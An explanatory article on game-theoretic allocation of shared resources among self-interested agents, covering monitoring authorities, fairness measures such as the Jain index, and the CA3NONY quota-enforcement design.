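# Monitoring Authorities and the Fair Allocation of Shared Resources among Self-Interested Agents

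## The allocation problem and what a monitoring authority does

A monitoring authority is a trusted third party that observes how agents use a shared resource and enforces the rules of access. The agents may be people, firms, ships or computer programs. Each acts in its own interest, and there is not enough of the resource for all of them to use it at once. The authority has to see who used the resource and make overuse not worthwhile for them. Its job is narrower than a planner's because it does not have to decide who should get what or know what anyone wants.

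The usual example is radio communication. Several wireless devices share a channel, and time on the channel is divided into equal slots. If exactly one device transmits in a slot, its message gets through. If two transmit, the signals interfere, both messages fail, and both devices waste battery power. If none transmits, the slot is wasted. Each device does best when it is the only one transmitting, but none has advance information about what the others will do.

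### The repeated allocation game

*Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) models this situation as a game with N agents and R identical resources, where N is usually much larger than R. At each time step, an agent either tries to access one resource or yields. An agent receives a payoff of 1 if it accesses a resource alone and 0 if it yields. If two or more agents try to access the same resource, they collide and each receives a negative payoff, such as −1. The same model fits autonomous cars looking for parking spaces or charging points, and workers dividing up tasks.

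The agents play this game repeatedly, and a payoff t steps away is worth δ^t times its face value, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Cigler (2013), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Resource Allocation Problems*, interprets δ as either a measure of impatience or the probability that the game continues for another round. With δ = 0.9, a successful transmission ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 times as much as one now.

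Another important assumption is that an agent knows only its own past actions and whether they succeeded. After a collision, it knows that another agent wanted the same resource, but not which one.

### Efficient, fair, or both

With two agents and one resource, the payoffs in a single step are as follows (A's payoff first):

| | B yields | B accesses |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A accesses | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

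An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone; the basic version is the Nash equilibrium. The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, A always accesses the resource and B always yields. B would go from 0 to −1 by contesting the resource, and A would go from 1 to 0 by yielding. The resource is never idle and the total payoff is 1 per step, the most the pair can get, but all of it goes to A. The other equilibrium is the same with the roles reversed.

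There is also an equilibrium that treats the agents alike. Suppose each accesses with probability p, independently of the other. An agent will randomise only if both actions pay equally well. Yielding pays 0. Accessing pays 1 when the other yields and −1 when it does not, so the condition is

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−1) = 0, which gives p = 1/2.

Half the time one agent succeeds, a quarter of the time they collide, and a quarter of the time the resource sits unused. The expected total is ½ · 1 + ¼ · (−2) = 0, so the expected losses from collisions cancel the expected gains from using the resource.

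Changing the cost of a collision does not help. If a collision costs c, the same calculation gives p = 1/(1 + c), so at a cost of 2, the case Cigler works through, each agent accesses a third of the time. The agents grow more cautious but no richer, because accessing must still pay exactly what yielding pays, which is nothing. (Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, attach the fraction 1/(c + 1) to staying quiet; the condition above puts it on transmitting.)

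Taking turns avoids the dilemma. If A accesses in even-numbered slots and B in odd-numbered ones, every slot carries a message and each agent gets half of them. Neither agent gains by deviating alone, since accessing out of turn causes a collision and yielding on its own turn gives up a payoff of 1. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The agents condition their actions on a shared signal, here the parity of the slot number, and neither does better by ignoring it. Discounting leaves a small inequality, because the second agent's stream is worth δ times the first's. At δ = 0.9 the two streams are worth about 5.3 and 4.7, and the difference hardly matters for patient agents.

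### Finding the turns without a coordinator

Two identical agents can know that taking turns is best and still not know who goes first. Cigler gives the example of two wireless sensors taken at random from one production line and put in a room with a single frequency. The factory could program half of its sensors to use odd slots and half to use even slots, but a random pair would then be as likely to use the same slots, and collide every time, as to alternate.

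Recent evidence suggests that agents which learn from experience don't start taking turns on their own, at least if they are simple learners. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two to ten agents competed repeatedly for one prize. A sole winner took the whole prize, a partial tie gave each claimant a small share, and a tie among all of them gave nothing. Each agent ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. On the paper's main measure of alternation, the trained agents scored 34% to 74% below agents that acted at random. With ten agents, the result was about as good as two of them taking turns while the other eight got nothing. Yet the lowest total reward was often more than 90% of the highest, so a designer who checked only the totals could have missed the failure. A version with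 neural networks, tested with three agents, did no better. The paper leaves open whether more sophisticated learners would.

Cigler and Faltings took a different route and gave the agents a rule for sorting themselves out. It needs a signal that everyone can observe and that takes K different values, such as a common clock or the last digits of a stock price. The signal has nothing to do with the resource; the authors call it "stupid". Each agent keeps a table with one entry per signal value, and the entry names either a channel to transmit on or silence. At the start the agent fills in every entry with a random channel. When a signal value comes up, the agent does what its entry prescribes:

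- If it transmits and succeeds, it keeps the entry.
- If it transmits and collides, it changes the entry to silence with some fixed probability p, and otherwise keeps it.
- If the entry is silence, it listens to a randomly chosen channel, and if that channel is free it claims it for this signal value.

The process settles when every channel has exactly one owner for every signal value. After that, there are no collisions or idle slots. In ALOHA, an early protocol in which devices transmit at random, only about 37% of slots carry a successful message. The expected number of steps to settle grows logarithmically with the number of agents when there is one channel and one signal value, and is polynomial in the general case.

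The outcome is efficient but only roughly fair, because chance decides who wins each signal value. With ten agents, one channel and ten signal values, each agent owns one value on average, but has a (9/10)^10, or about 35%, chance of owning none. The Jain index, a measure of equality that reaches 1 when all shares are equal, is 10/19, or about 0.53. Adding signal values makes the shares more equal, but the index in this example exceeds 0.9 only with more than 81 values.

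### The bully

The larger problem is that the rule works only if everyone follows it, as Cigler and Faltings themselves point out. A self-interested agent can use the bully strategy, which is to keep accessing the resource until the others give up.

The name comes from Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*. Their Bully strategy finds the fixed action that earns it the most once the opponent has adapted, and always plays it. They tested it in Chicken, where, as in the allocation game, each player does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. A player who stands firm earns 3.5 if the other backs down and 1 if neither does. Against learning opponents, Bully averaged about 3.37 per round, slightly below 3.5, as one would expect given that the learner stood firm in 5% of rounds while exploring at random. Most pairings of two learners averaged about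 2.5. Littman and Stone observe that there is "an incentive to act stupid" in such a game.

Taking another device's slots is just as advantageous under the cooperative rule. Suppose two devices, A and B, have settled into alternate slots, with a back-off probability of ½, and A starts transmitting in B's slots as well. A loses 1 in each collision, and B gives up the slot with probability ½ after each one, so A should expect two collisions. A then gains an extra 1 in every cycle, so it recovers the expected loss after two more cycles and comes out ahead from then on. B keeps listening for a free slot but never finds one.

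Turn-taking is an equilibrium only among agents that keep their own turns whatever happens. Agents that are still learning cannot do this, because they find their turns by backing off after collisions, and the bully exploits this. They also cannot yield at first and hold firm later unless they can distinguish a bully from a newcomer that is still looking for a slot, and a collision with either looks the same.

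To survive without goodwill, a convention would have to pass a stricter test called subgame perfection. Each agent's strategy must remain a best response after every possible history of play, including histories that would never arise if everybody complied. This rules out empty threats, which an agent would rather not carry out when the time came. Unenforced courtesy fails this test because, even at the start of play, an agent facing courteous opponents can do better with a different strategy.

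If all users transmit too aggressively, their transmissions collide. *DOMINO*, a study of cheating on public Wi-Fi networks by Raya, Aad and colleagues, cites a theoretical result that when several users cheat, either the network collapses or one cheater ends up dominating it.

Agents can sometimes police each other. Littman and Stone also tested a strategy called Godfather, which cooperates as long as the opponent does and otherwise holds the opponent to the payoff the opponent can guarantee itself. Against a learner that could remember its own previous move, Godfather averaged 2.95 in Chicken, close to the 3 that each player gets when both cooperate. But Godfather has one opponent and sees every move it makes, while an agent in a crowd that learns only "success" or "failure" cannot tell whom to threaten.

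Wi-Fi is a case with more players. Stations wait a random time before transmitting, and a selfish station can gain an advantage by drawing its waiting times from a shorter range. In the simulations of *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* (2013), all the other stations ran GAS, an algorithm designed to counter this. With ten stations, a selfish one that chose the best range for itself got no more throughput than an honest one. So an outside authority is not strictly necessary, but this defence depends on all the other stations running the right software, and Raya and colleagues found that minor changes to a network card's driver were enough to cheat.

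Cigler considered what purely rational agents would do if the first agent to get a resource alone kept it permanently. When there are few resources and many agents, their expected payoff is zero, because they compete so hard for permanent access that their losses from competing cancel out its value.

### Observing, recording, judging, sanctioning

Danassis and Faltings conclude that an outcome both efficient and fair requires some external authority, and they limit its duties to tracking successful accesses and enforcing a quota through punishment. Another remedy is to charge a price for each use, so that agents that take more pay more. A central scheduler can also assign every slot, which works well as long as the scheduler stays in operation and the agents report their needs truthfully and trust its instructions.

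A monitoring authority has four functions, though the same body need not perform all of them. It observes by detecting uses of the resource and identifying the agent responsible for each. This is its main contribution, and the agents could not do it themselves. It records use, because a quota covers a period and applying it requires knowing what happened earlier in that period. It judges by comparing the record with the rule. It sanctions by imposing a loss on whoever broke the rule.

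Many settings already have a party that could do the monitoring. Danassis and Faltings mention the access point of a wireless network, which already carries the traffic, and the port authority that manages ships. Where no suitable party exists, a human or software attendant can monitor each parking space or charging station. These attendants have to share their logs, because a car that charges once at each of five stations may be taking more than its share, but each attendant sees only one visit.

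DOMINO, the system that Raya and colleagues built, separates these functions in practice. The software runs in or near a Wi-Fi access point. It collects traces of each station's traffic over short periods and runs a series of tests on them, each for one way of cheating. Another component then decides whether the station is cheating. The software only informs the network operator, who may send a penalty bill, slow down the service, cut it off, or ask the user to bring in the device for examination.

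Raya and colleagues catch stations that jump the queue by checking their waiting times, which the protocol prescribes. They do not treat heavy traffic alone as cheating, because a video stream legitimately needs to send far more data than a voice call. A quota of one access per agent per cycle is easier to police, because the authority only has to count accesses.

### Preventing a violation and punishing it

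An authority can prevent a violation or punish it. A car park, for instance, can prevent parking without a valid ticket by installing a barrier, or punish it with a fine. Prevention requires control over the resource itself, which often nobody has. For example, an access point can refuse to forward packets from a device that transmits in the wrong slot, which makes the transmission useless to the sender, but it cannot stop the device from emitting a signal that spoils someone else's message.

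Danassis and Faltings rely on punishment in their argument, but their algorithm replaces it with a simple flag that stops an agent from trying again once it has had its access for the cycle. The simulations therefore show how well the agents coordinate when nobody exceeds the quota. They don't test whether a given punishment would keep real agents within it.

One advantage of punishment over a barrier is that it allows exceptions. An agent facing a fine can still break the rule and pay, which might be the right thing to do if its message is an emergency call. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) see the purpose of sanctions as promoting compliance while preserving the agents' autonomy.

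That flexibility requires a sanction large enough to deter violations. In the two-device example, a bully that takes both slots of every cycle gains 1 per cycle over its fair share. If the authority catches it every time, any sanction above 1 per cycle removes the motive. If the authority misses some violations, the sanction has to be larger.

Sanctions also differ in whom they punish. Danassis and Faltings allow for individual punishment, such as refusing to relay the offender's packets, and for group punishment, in which the authority denies access to everyone once the agents exceed the quotas. Group punishment can work with less detailed monitoring, since enforcing a limit on total use only requires measuring the total. But agents that kept to their share also lose access.

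## Deciding what counts as a fair share

An authority can hold agents to a share only if someone has defined the share and the authority can observe whether an agent has exceeded it. A limit of one access per agent per cycle meets both conditions. If each agent is instead entitled to as much as it needs, someone must first define how to measure need, and even then the measurement may depend on facts that only the agent knows.

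### Four targets

Suppose two devices, A and B, share twelve slots. Each access is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. A has enough data to fill 24 slots and B has enough to fill 12. B's owner pays three times the fee that A's owner pays. Four common ideas of fairness give four different splits:

| Target | What is equal for A and B | A's slots | B's slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | number of accesses | 6 | 6 |
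| Equal benefit | accesses × value of each | 4 | 8 |
| Access by need | accesses ÷ demand | 8 | 4 |
| Shares by entitlement | accesses ÷ fee paid | 3 | 9 |

*A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) separates choosing what to equalise from measuring how equal it is. It leaves the choice to the people who run and use the system, but its examples show that the choice can depend on how users pay. If users of a computer network pay according to distance, those far away may expect the same response time as those nearby. If everybody pays the same, equal response time per link crossed may be more reasonable.

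The same system can be fair on one measure and unfair on another. In one model, several users send packets along a single path, and each user has a limit on how many packets it can have in transit. Every user gets the same response time regardless of its limit. But throughput is proportional to the limit, so a user with three times another's limit gets three times the throughput.

### Measuring equality

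The Jain index for N agents with shares x₁ to x_N is

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²)).

The shares can be accesses, benefits, or accesses divided by demand or entitlement. If k of the N agents split everything equally, the index is k/N, so it ranges from 1/N, when one agent takes everything, to 1, when all agents have equal shares.

Take 16 agents and 4 resources, one of the cases that Danassis and Faltings simulate. If the same four agents win in each of four slots, they end up with four accesses each and the others with none:

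J = 16² / (16 · 4 · 4²) = 256/1024 = 0.25.

If the agents rotate so that each gets one access in the four slots, J = 16² / (16 · 16) = 1.

Jain, Chiu and Hawe preferred this formula to simpler ones for practical reasons. Variance depends on the unit of measurement. If three people receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars, the variance of their shares is 4 in dollars but 40,000 in cents. The ratio of the smallest share to the largest avoids this problem but ignores the shares in between. If the middle person's share rises to 4 dollars, the ratio stays at 1/5, while the Jain index rises from 0.77 to 0.79. The index also has a useful lower bound. If the largest share is at most K times the smallest, the index is at least 4K/(K + 1)², which is 0.75 for K = 3. A designer who sets both a floor and a ceiling on shares can therefore guarantee a minimum score.

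The index has two limitations that matter to an authority. It doesn't depend on the total allocated, so sixteen agents with one access each score 1 whether those accesses took four slots or four hundred. A designer has to measure waste separately. The index also scores an agent that wanted nothing the same as one that others shut out. If four of the sixteen agents have nothing to send in some cycle and the other twelve get one access each, J is 0.75, although no agent has reason to complain. The authority can fix this by dividing each agent's allocation by its demand and counting an agent that got all it wanted as 1, but then it has to know the demands.

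### The measuring period

With 16 agents and four resources, the perfect rotation scores 0.25 after its first slot, the same as the monopoly. It reaches 0.5 after two slots, 0.75 after three and 1 after four. No rule could do better, because four resources can serve only four agents at a time. In general, N agents sharing R indivisible resources cannot receive equal shares over any period shorter than N/R slots.

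A different drawback of a long period is that agents can have equal totals and still wait very different times. Suppose the quota is ten accesses in every 40 slots. Four agents could occupy all the resources for the first ten slots, four others for the next ten, and so on. The index would be 1 at the end of the period. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the last group's accesses are worth only about 4% as much as the first group's, valued at the start. If the groups rotate after every slot, the last group's accesses are worth about 73% as much.

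*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem by comparing two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under the first plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the second, each country receives 10,000 every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan B has none for two months. The Jain index of cumulative doses under the first plan is 0.5 after the first and second months, 0.9 after the third and 1 after the fourth. Under the second plan it is 1 throughout.

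They distinguish several times at which one might assess fairness:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the end of the process.
- Periodic fairness looks at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness looks at every step.
- Bounded fairness looks whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

Slots on a channel cannot be divided equally at every step, so a designer who wants equal access has to use an interval of at least one full rotation. Beyond that minimum, the right length depends on how much a delay hurts the agents.

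A related choice is how far back to count. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who is the only user for ten steps before Bob joins. If the rule is to equalise totals since the beginning, Bob may get everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. If the rule ignores the past entirely, small advantages can accumulate for ever. Kumar and Yeoh compromise by multiplying each agent's old total by a factor between 0 and 1 at every step before adding the new allocation. Suppose each access counts as 1, the factor is 0.9, and the resource goes to whoever has the lower total. Alice's ten accesses count as about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and he overtakes her after five accesses, whereas without discounting he would need ten to draw level.

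Kumar and Yeoh discount mainly because a full total grows without limit, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to find a fair policy. The discounted total in this example can never exceed 10. Unlimited growth is less of a problem for an authority that only keeps a count, but it still has to deal with the latecomer problem. A simple solution is a quota that resets every period. Past accesses count in full until the period ends and not at all afterwards, so Bob gets the same quota as Alice from the next period on. Full memory makes more sense when the purpose is to make up for past disadvantage, as in Kumar and Yeoh's example of education funding.

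### Access fairness and reward fairness

Equal access can still leave agents with very unequal benefits. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022) defines one measure for access and another for benefits. In its model, two agents drawn at random from a large population compete for a resource at each step, using tokens called karma that agents gain by yielding. An agent's urgency is how much it would lose by going without the resource at that moment.

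Access fairness compares the agents' win rates, where an agent's win rate is the fraction of its competitions that it won. The score is the negative of the standard deviation of these rates across agents, so the best possible score is 0. Because the win rate counts only the competitions an agent took part in, seldom competing does not make an agent look deprived.

Reward fairness does the same with average rewards. An agent's reward is 0 when it gets the resource and minus its urgency when it has to yield. Computing this measure therefore requires the agents' urgencies, which a record of accesses does not contain. Suppose A and B alternate for four rounds, starting with A, and both have urgencies of 9, 1, 9 and 1. A gets the resource in both urgent rounds, so its average reward is −0.5 and B's is −4.5. If both had an urgency of 5 throughout, each would average −2.5, but the authority's log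 would still be A, B, A, B.

### Turn-taking and the all-knowing dictator

Elokda and colleagues compare their scheme with two benchmarks. Strict turn-taking aims to make access as fair as possible by giving the resource to whichever competitor has won the smaller fraction of its past competitions, and it needs only a record of those competitions. The "omniscient benevolent dictator" maximizes the total reward by always serving the more urgent agent. This requires knowing everyone's urgency, which no real authority does, so the dictator's total reward is an upper limit to compare other schemes with.

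The two can differ greatly even when they give everyone equal access. In the following example, the benefit of each access is the urgency of the agent that gets it:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's urgency | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | |
| B's urgency | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | |
| Alternation | A (1) | B (9) | A (9) | B (1) | 20 |
| By urgency | B (9) | B (9) | A (9) | A (9) | 36 |

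Each agent gets two accesses under either rule. Each also gets half of the total benefit, 10 under alternation and 18 under allocation by urgency. The dictator's allocation is therefore as equal as alternation in both accesses and benefit, and both agents prefer it.

This result depends on the agents being urgent equally often. Elokda and colleagues also consider a population in which nine agents in ten are highly urgent 10% of the time and the rest are highly urgent 50% of the time. The dictator gives the resource to this more urgent minority in 68% of their competitions and to the others in 48% of theirs. Whether this is fair depends on whether the minority has greater needs or just a lower threshold for calling something urgent. Elokda and colleagues caution that their urgency numbers are better suited to comparing the same agent at different times than to comparing different agents.

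### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is the total benefit lost by requiring a fair allocation. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) expresses this loss relative to the highest total that any allocation achieves. The survey *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023) instead divides the highest total of any allocation by the highest total of any fair one. If requiring fairness loses no benefit, the price is 0 on the first definition and 1 on the second.

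In the four-round example, the highest possible total is 36. If fairness means two accesses each over the four rounds, the best fair allocation also yields 36, so the price of fairness is zero. If only the measuring period changes, so that fairness means one access each in every two rounds, every fair allocation yields 20. The loss is then 16/36, or 44%, and the ratio of the two totals is 1.8.

This gives a designer a reason to prefer longer periods. With a quota of two accesses per four rounds, A can save both of its accesses for the rounds when its need is urgent, and B can use its own at the start. The authority doesn't have to know anything about urgency, but it also can't ensure that the agents time their accesses well. If A takes the first two rounds and B the last two, both keep to the quota, but the total is only 4.

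*The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2019) introduces a measure of this risk, the strong price of fairness, which compares the best allocation with the worst fair one. It is useful when a rule guarantees fairness but doesn't determine which fair allocation will result, as when an authority only enforces a quota. In the example, the strong price is 36/4 = 9 with the four-round quota and 1.8 with the two-round quota. So the longer period allows a better outcome but also a much worse one.

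Fairness can reduce the total urgency served even when it is measured over a long period. If A's urgencies are 9, 9, 9 and 1 and B's are all 1, the highest possible total is 28, but with two accesses each the agents can reach only 20, a loss of 29%. Like the dictator's rule, this calculation assumes that one unit of A's urgency is worth the same as one unit of B's.

### What a record of use can support

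An authority that sees only who used what can enforce equal access by counting each agent's uses. It can also enforce shares based on entitlement if it has a list of the entitlements. In the twelve-slot example, it would set quotas of 3 for A and 9 for B. People may disagree about whether the fee is the right basis, but they can settle that before the authority starts work. Under either rule, the authority can stop an agent from taking more than its share, but it cannot make an agent use its share or find a free slot.

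Need is harder to judge because the authority usually sees only part of it. A port authority can see that a ship is waiting, but not what the delay costs the owner, who has a reason to exaggerate if asked. In the twelve-slot example, B could raise its share from 4 slots to 6 by claiming a demand of 24 instead of 12. Equal benefit creates the opposite incentive, because A could go from 4 slots to 6 by claiming that each access is worth only 1 to it.

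A single false claim of urgency is hard to detect. Elokda and colleagues note that if the same agents interact for long enough, and the authority knows how often each should be urgent, it could check whether an agent claims urgency more often than expected. Otherwise, the authority needs either to audit claims against evidence or to charge agents money or tokens each time they claim priority.

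## A worked design for enforcing equal quotas

Equal access is the easiest of the four targets to enforce, and Danassis and Faltings have worked out a full design for it, called CA3NONY (Contextual Anti-coordination in Ad-hoc Anonymous games). Agents anti-coordinate when they do best by choosing different actions from one another. The design combines a courteous convention, under which agents that collide tend to give way, with a monitoring authority that allows each agent one successful access per cycle.

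### The rule each agent follows

The agents play the same allocation game as before, with N agents and R identical resources. A public signal repeatedly cycles through K values, where K is N/R rounded up, so 16 agents with 4 resources need four values. Each cycle has K × R places, which is at least N, so every agent can have one.

Most of the rule comes from Cigler and Faltings. Each agent has a table with one entry per signal value. It backs off with a constant probability p after a collision and claims a free resource if it finds one while monitoring. The starting table is random and may already contain "yield" entries.

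The important addition is the quota, which stops an agent that has had a success from making further attempts until the next cycle, even if its table names a resource for a later signal value. Without the quota, some agents win several signal values and others win none, so a signal with only N/R values gives an expected Jain index of N/(2N − R), or 0.57 for 16 agents and 4 resources. With the quota, the index is 1 once the agents have settled.

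The quota also wastes capacity when N is not a multiple of R. With eleven agents and ten resources, the signal needs two values, so each cycle has 20 places for 11 permitted accesses and 45% of the capacity stays idle. Danassis and Faltings always simulated exact multiples, which avoid this waste. Whoever sets the signal must also know the number of agents, which Cigler and Faltings's agents did not need to know.

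### Four agents and two channels

With four agents and two radio channels, K is 2, and the signal can simply be whether the slot number is odd or even. Here is one possible run, in which the random choices happen to fall out quickly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table (odd / even) | 1 / 1 | 1 / yield | 2 / 2 | yield / 1 |
| Slot 1 (odd) | tries 1, collides, keeps entry | tries 1, collides, backs off | tries 2, succeeds | monitors 2, busy |
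| Slot 2 (even) | tries 1, collides, backs off | monitors 2, free, claims it | stays out, quota used | tries 1, collides, keeps entry |
| Slot 3 (odd) | tries 1, succeeds | monitors 1, busy | tries 2, succeeds | monitors 1, busy |
| Slot 4 (even) | monitors 1, busy | tries 2, succeeds | stays out, quota used | tries 1, succeeds |

From slot 3 onwards, A and C use the odd slots and B and D use the even ones. No agents collide, neither channel is idle, and each agent gets one access per cycle. If a collision reduces an agent's payoff by 1, then the total payoffs over the first four slots are 2 for C, 0 for B and D, and −1 for A.

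The quota matters in slot 2. C's table also lists channel 2 for even slots, so without the quota C would have transmitted again and B would have found the channel busy. The agents would then have settled with two accesses per cycle for C, one each for A and D, and none for B, which gives a Jain index of 0.67. C's table still lists channel 2 for even slots at the end of the run, so only the quota keeps C off the channel. If C ignored the quota, the first collision might well make B give up its place.

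### Two ways of keeping the record

The authority can keep a simple log of which agents have succeeded in the current cycle and wipe it when the cycle ends. It can also tell agents without their own sensors which resources are occupied.

A log reveals who used what. For cases where agents want to stay anonymous, Danassis and Faltings propose artificial cash, an internal currency that works like this:

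- Every agent starts with the same balance m, and the fee for using any resource is also m.
- An agent pays the fee before an access. If it collides, it gets the whole fee back. If it succeeds, the authority keeps a small commission, a fraction ξ of the fee, and returns the rest.
- At the end of each cycle, every fee falls by the same fraction ξ.

Suppose m is 100 and ξ is 1%. An agent that succeeds in the first cycle is left with 99, so it cannot afford a second access at 100. The fee then falls to 99, so in the next cycle the agent can again pay for exactly one access. The balance reflects what the agent did before, so the authority never has to look it up.

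Danassis and Faltings consider an agent that saves its cash to use two resources in one cycle. They argue that the agent would have to wait until the fee had fallen to m/2, which takes 69 cycles at a commission of 1% and longer at smaller commissions. If the commission cannot be small enough, the authorities can replace the currency from time to time and cancel the old one.

That argument holds only if the authority keeps the refund until the cycle is over. *Courtesy as a Means to Anti-coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives pseudocode in which the refund comes immediately after each access. An agent that sat out the first cycle would enter the second with 100 when the fee is 99. After one success it would hold 99.01, enough to pay again in the same cycle. Immediate refunds therefore let agents carry unused accesses forward, so the limit applies to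 the running total instead of to each cycle. Some designers might want that, since it lets an agent save its accesses for urgent moments, but the rotation relies on a per-cycle quota. Returning collision fees immediately and success fees at the end of the cycle would restore that quota.

Neither scheme replaces sanctions. Cash is enough where the authority controls entry, as at a car park with a barrier, but on a radio channel a device with an empty balance can transmit anyway. The 2018 version therefore calls for punishments wherever agents can use a resource without paying. These punishments are hard to reconcile with anonymity, since the authority has to identify a device before it can punish that device alone.

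Both schemes count only successes, so neither records deliberate collisions. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) distinguishes selfish players, who want the most for themselves, from jammers, who want to harm the others regardless of the harm to themselves. A jammer that collides in every slot never uses up its quota and, under the cash scheme, gets its money back each time.

### How long the agents take to settle

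The expected number of steps until every agent has its place is at most of the order of

N · (log(N/R) + 1) · (log N + R),

with N/R rounded up. For a fixed number of resources, the time therefore grows only a little faster than the number of agents.

The derivation of the bound starts with a single resource and a single signal value. All N agents may try to take the resource at once. After a collision, each of them drops out with probability p, so the number still competing shrinks by a constant fraction on average and falls to one or zero after about (1/p) · log N steps. If one agent is left, it keeps the resource, and if none is left, the others notice that the resource is free and compete for it again. With two agents left, the chance of ending with exactly one is 2(1 − p)/(2 − p), and Danassis and Faltings prove that this chance is never lower with more agents. Agents monitor one resource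 at a time, so with R resources they may need about R steps to find a free one. The remaining factors in the bound account for repeating this process for every resource and signal value.

If p is low, colliding agents keep colliding, but if it is high, they tend to leave together and have to start over. When there are many agents per resource, the part of the bound that depends on p is (2 − p)/(2p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The expression is 2.9 there and only 3.0 at p = 0.5, but it rises to 10.6 at p = 0.1.

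In the simulations, p did not significantly affect settling time, but it did affect payoffs because it changes how many collisions agents have before they settle. With two resources and four agents, the average payoff was 45.7 at p = 2 − √2 and 37.6 at p = 0.1. With 16 resources and 256 agents, the best of the five values tested was 0.9. Agents don't know how crowded the system is, so they can't adjust p to match. Danassis and Faltings therefore use 2 − √2 throughout as a safe choice.

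One step in the derivation is not fully rigorous. The bound is carried over from Cigler and Faltings's rule, in which each signal value is a separate contest and the winner keeps its slot. Under the quota, the contests are linked, because an agent that holds an even slot may find a free odd slot, claim it, and leave the even slot for another agent to take. The published proof does not cover these moves. The simulated agents followed the quota and still settled quickly, so the gap probably affects the proof more than the result.

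### Why courtesy is nearly a best response

The central theorem is that courtesy is an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium when agents are patient enough. For any small fraction ε, there is a threshold δ₀ below 1 such that, if the discount factor δ is at least δ₀ and all the other agents are courteous, a courteous agent expects more than (1 − ε) times the payoff of its best possible strategy. This holds from any point in the game onwards.

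The proof compares the most that a clever agent could earn with the least that a courteous one should expect. Because of the quota, even the cleverest agent gets at most one access every K steps. Starting at once and never colliding, it earns

1 + δ^K + δ^(2K) + … = 1/(1 − δ^K).

For the courteous agent, suppose that the agents take T steps to settle on average and that a collision costs c. At worst the agent collides in every one of those steps. After that it has one access per cycle for good. Dividing this worst case by the clever agent's maximum gives

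courteous payoff / best payoff ≥ δ^T − c · (1 − δ^T) · (1 − δ^K)/(1 − δ).

As δ approaches 1, δ^T also approaches 1 and the fraction at the end approaches K. The factor (1 − δ^T) approaches 0 and takes the whole collision term with it, so the ratio approaches 1. (The formula takes the clever agent's maximum from the 2019 paper and the courteous agent's minimum from the 2018 version. The 2019 proof charges for only one collision per cycle, though an agent can have several. The limit is the same.)

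The quota limits what the clever agent can earn. If that agent could use a resource in every slot, it could earn 1/(1 − δ), roughly K times as much, and the ratio would only be guaranteed to approach 1/K. The quota also protects the courteous agent's income, because every agent is sure to end up with a place only if none can hold two. An agent can still refuse to back off when competing for its first place, but its only advantage is that it will usually get that place sooner than the others.

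The proof also relies on agents being very patient, with δ close to 1. As an illustration, suppose there are 16 agents, 4 resources, a collision cost of 1, and an average settling time of 100 steps. The formula then guarantees a courteous agent 95% of the best payoff at δ = 0.9999 and 52% at δ = 0.999. At δ = 0.99 the result is negative, so there is no useful guarantee. These figures are low because the formula assumes that agents collide in every slot while they learn, which real agents do not. The simulations give a better idea of what happens at δ = 0.99.

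### The comparison with bandit algorithms

Danassis and Faltings compared CA3NONY with four general-purpose bandit algorithms that were well established at the time. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the payoff of the one it picked. It is designed to keep regret low, where regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best strategy would have earned in hindsight. EXP3 does not use the public signal. CEXP3 runs a separate copy of EXP3 for each signal value. EXP4 bases its choices on a set of "experts", each of which assigns an action to each signal value, and EXP4.P is a variant whose results are less erratic.

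The comparison gave the bandit algorithms some advantages. The authority enforced the quota for them too, and when it barred them from a resource, they could still observe it without penalty. The experts behind EXP4 and EXP4.P recommended only fair rotations of the kind CA3NONY settles into, partly for speed, since the unrestricted versions could not handle 64 or more agents. This restriction also made the allocations much fairer. In the 2018 version, it raised the average Jain index of EXP4 and EXP4.P from 0.72 to about 1 with two resources, and from 0.62 to about 1 with four.

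All results are averages over 128 runs. In the main tests, the number of signal values equalled the number of resources, so 2, 4, 8 and 16 resources meant 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. With four resources, CA3NONY reached full use of the resources more than a hundred times faster than the bandits, which had not reached it after a million steps. In larger tests, with up to 16,384 agents, it settled between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than EXP3, even though EXP3 only had to reach 90% use. In several of those tests, EXP3 had not reached 90% after 150 million steps.

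The Jain index at the end of the runs was as follows:

| Resources | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA3NONY | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EXP4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| EXP4.P | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| CEXP3 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| EXP3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

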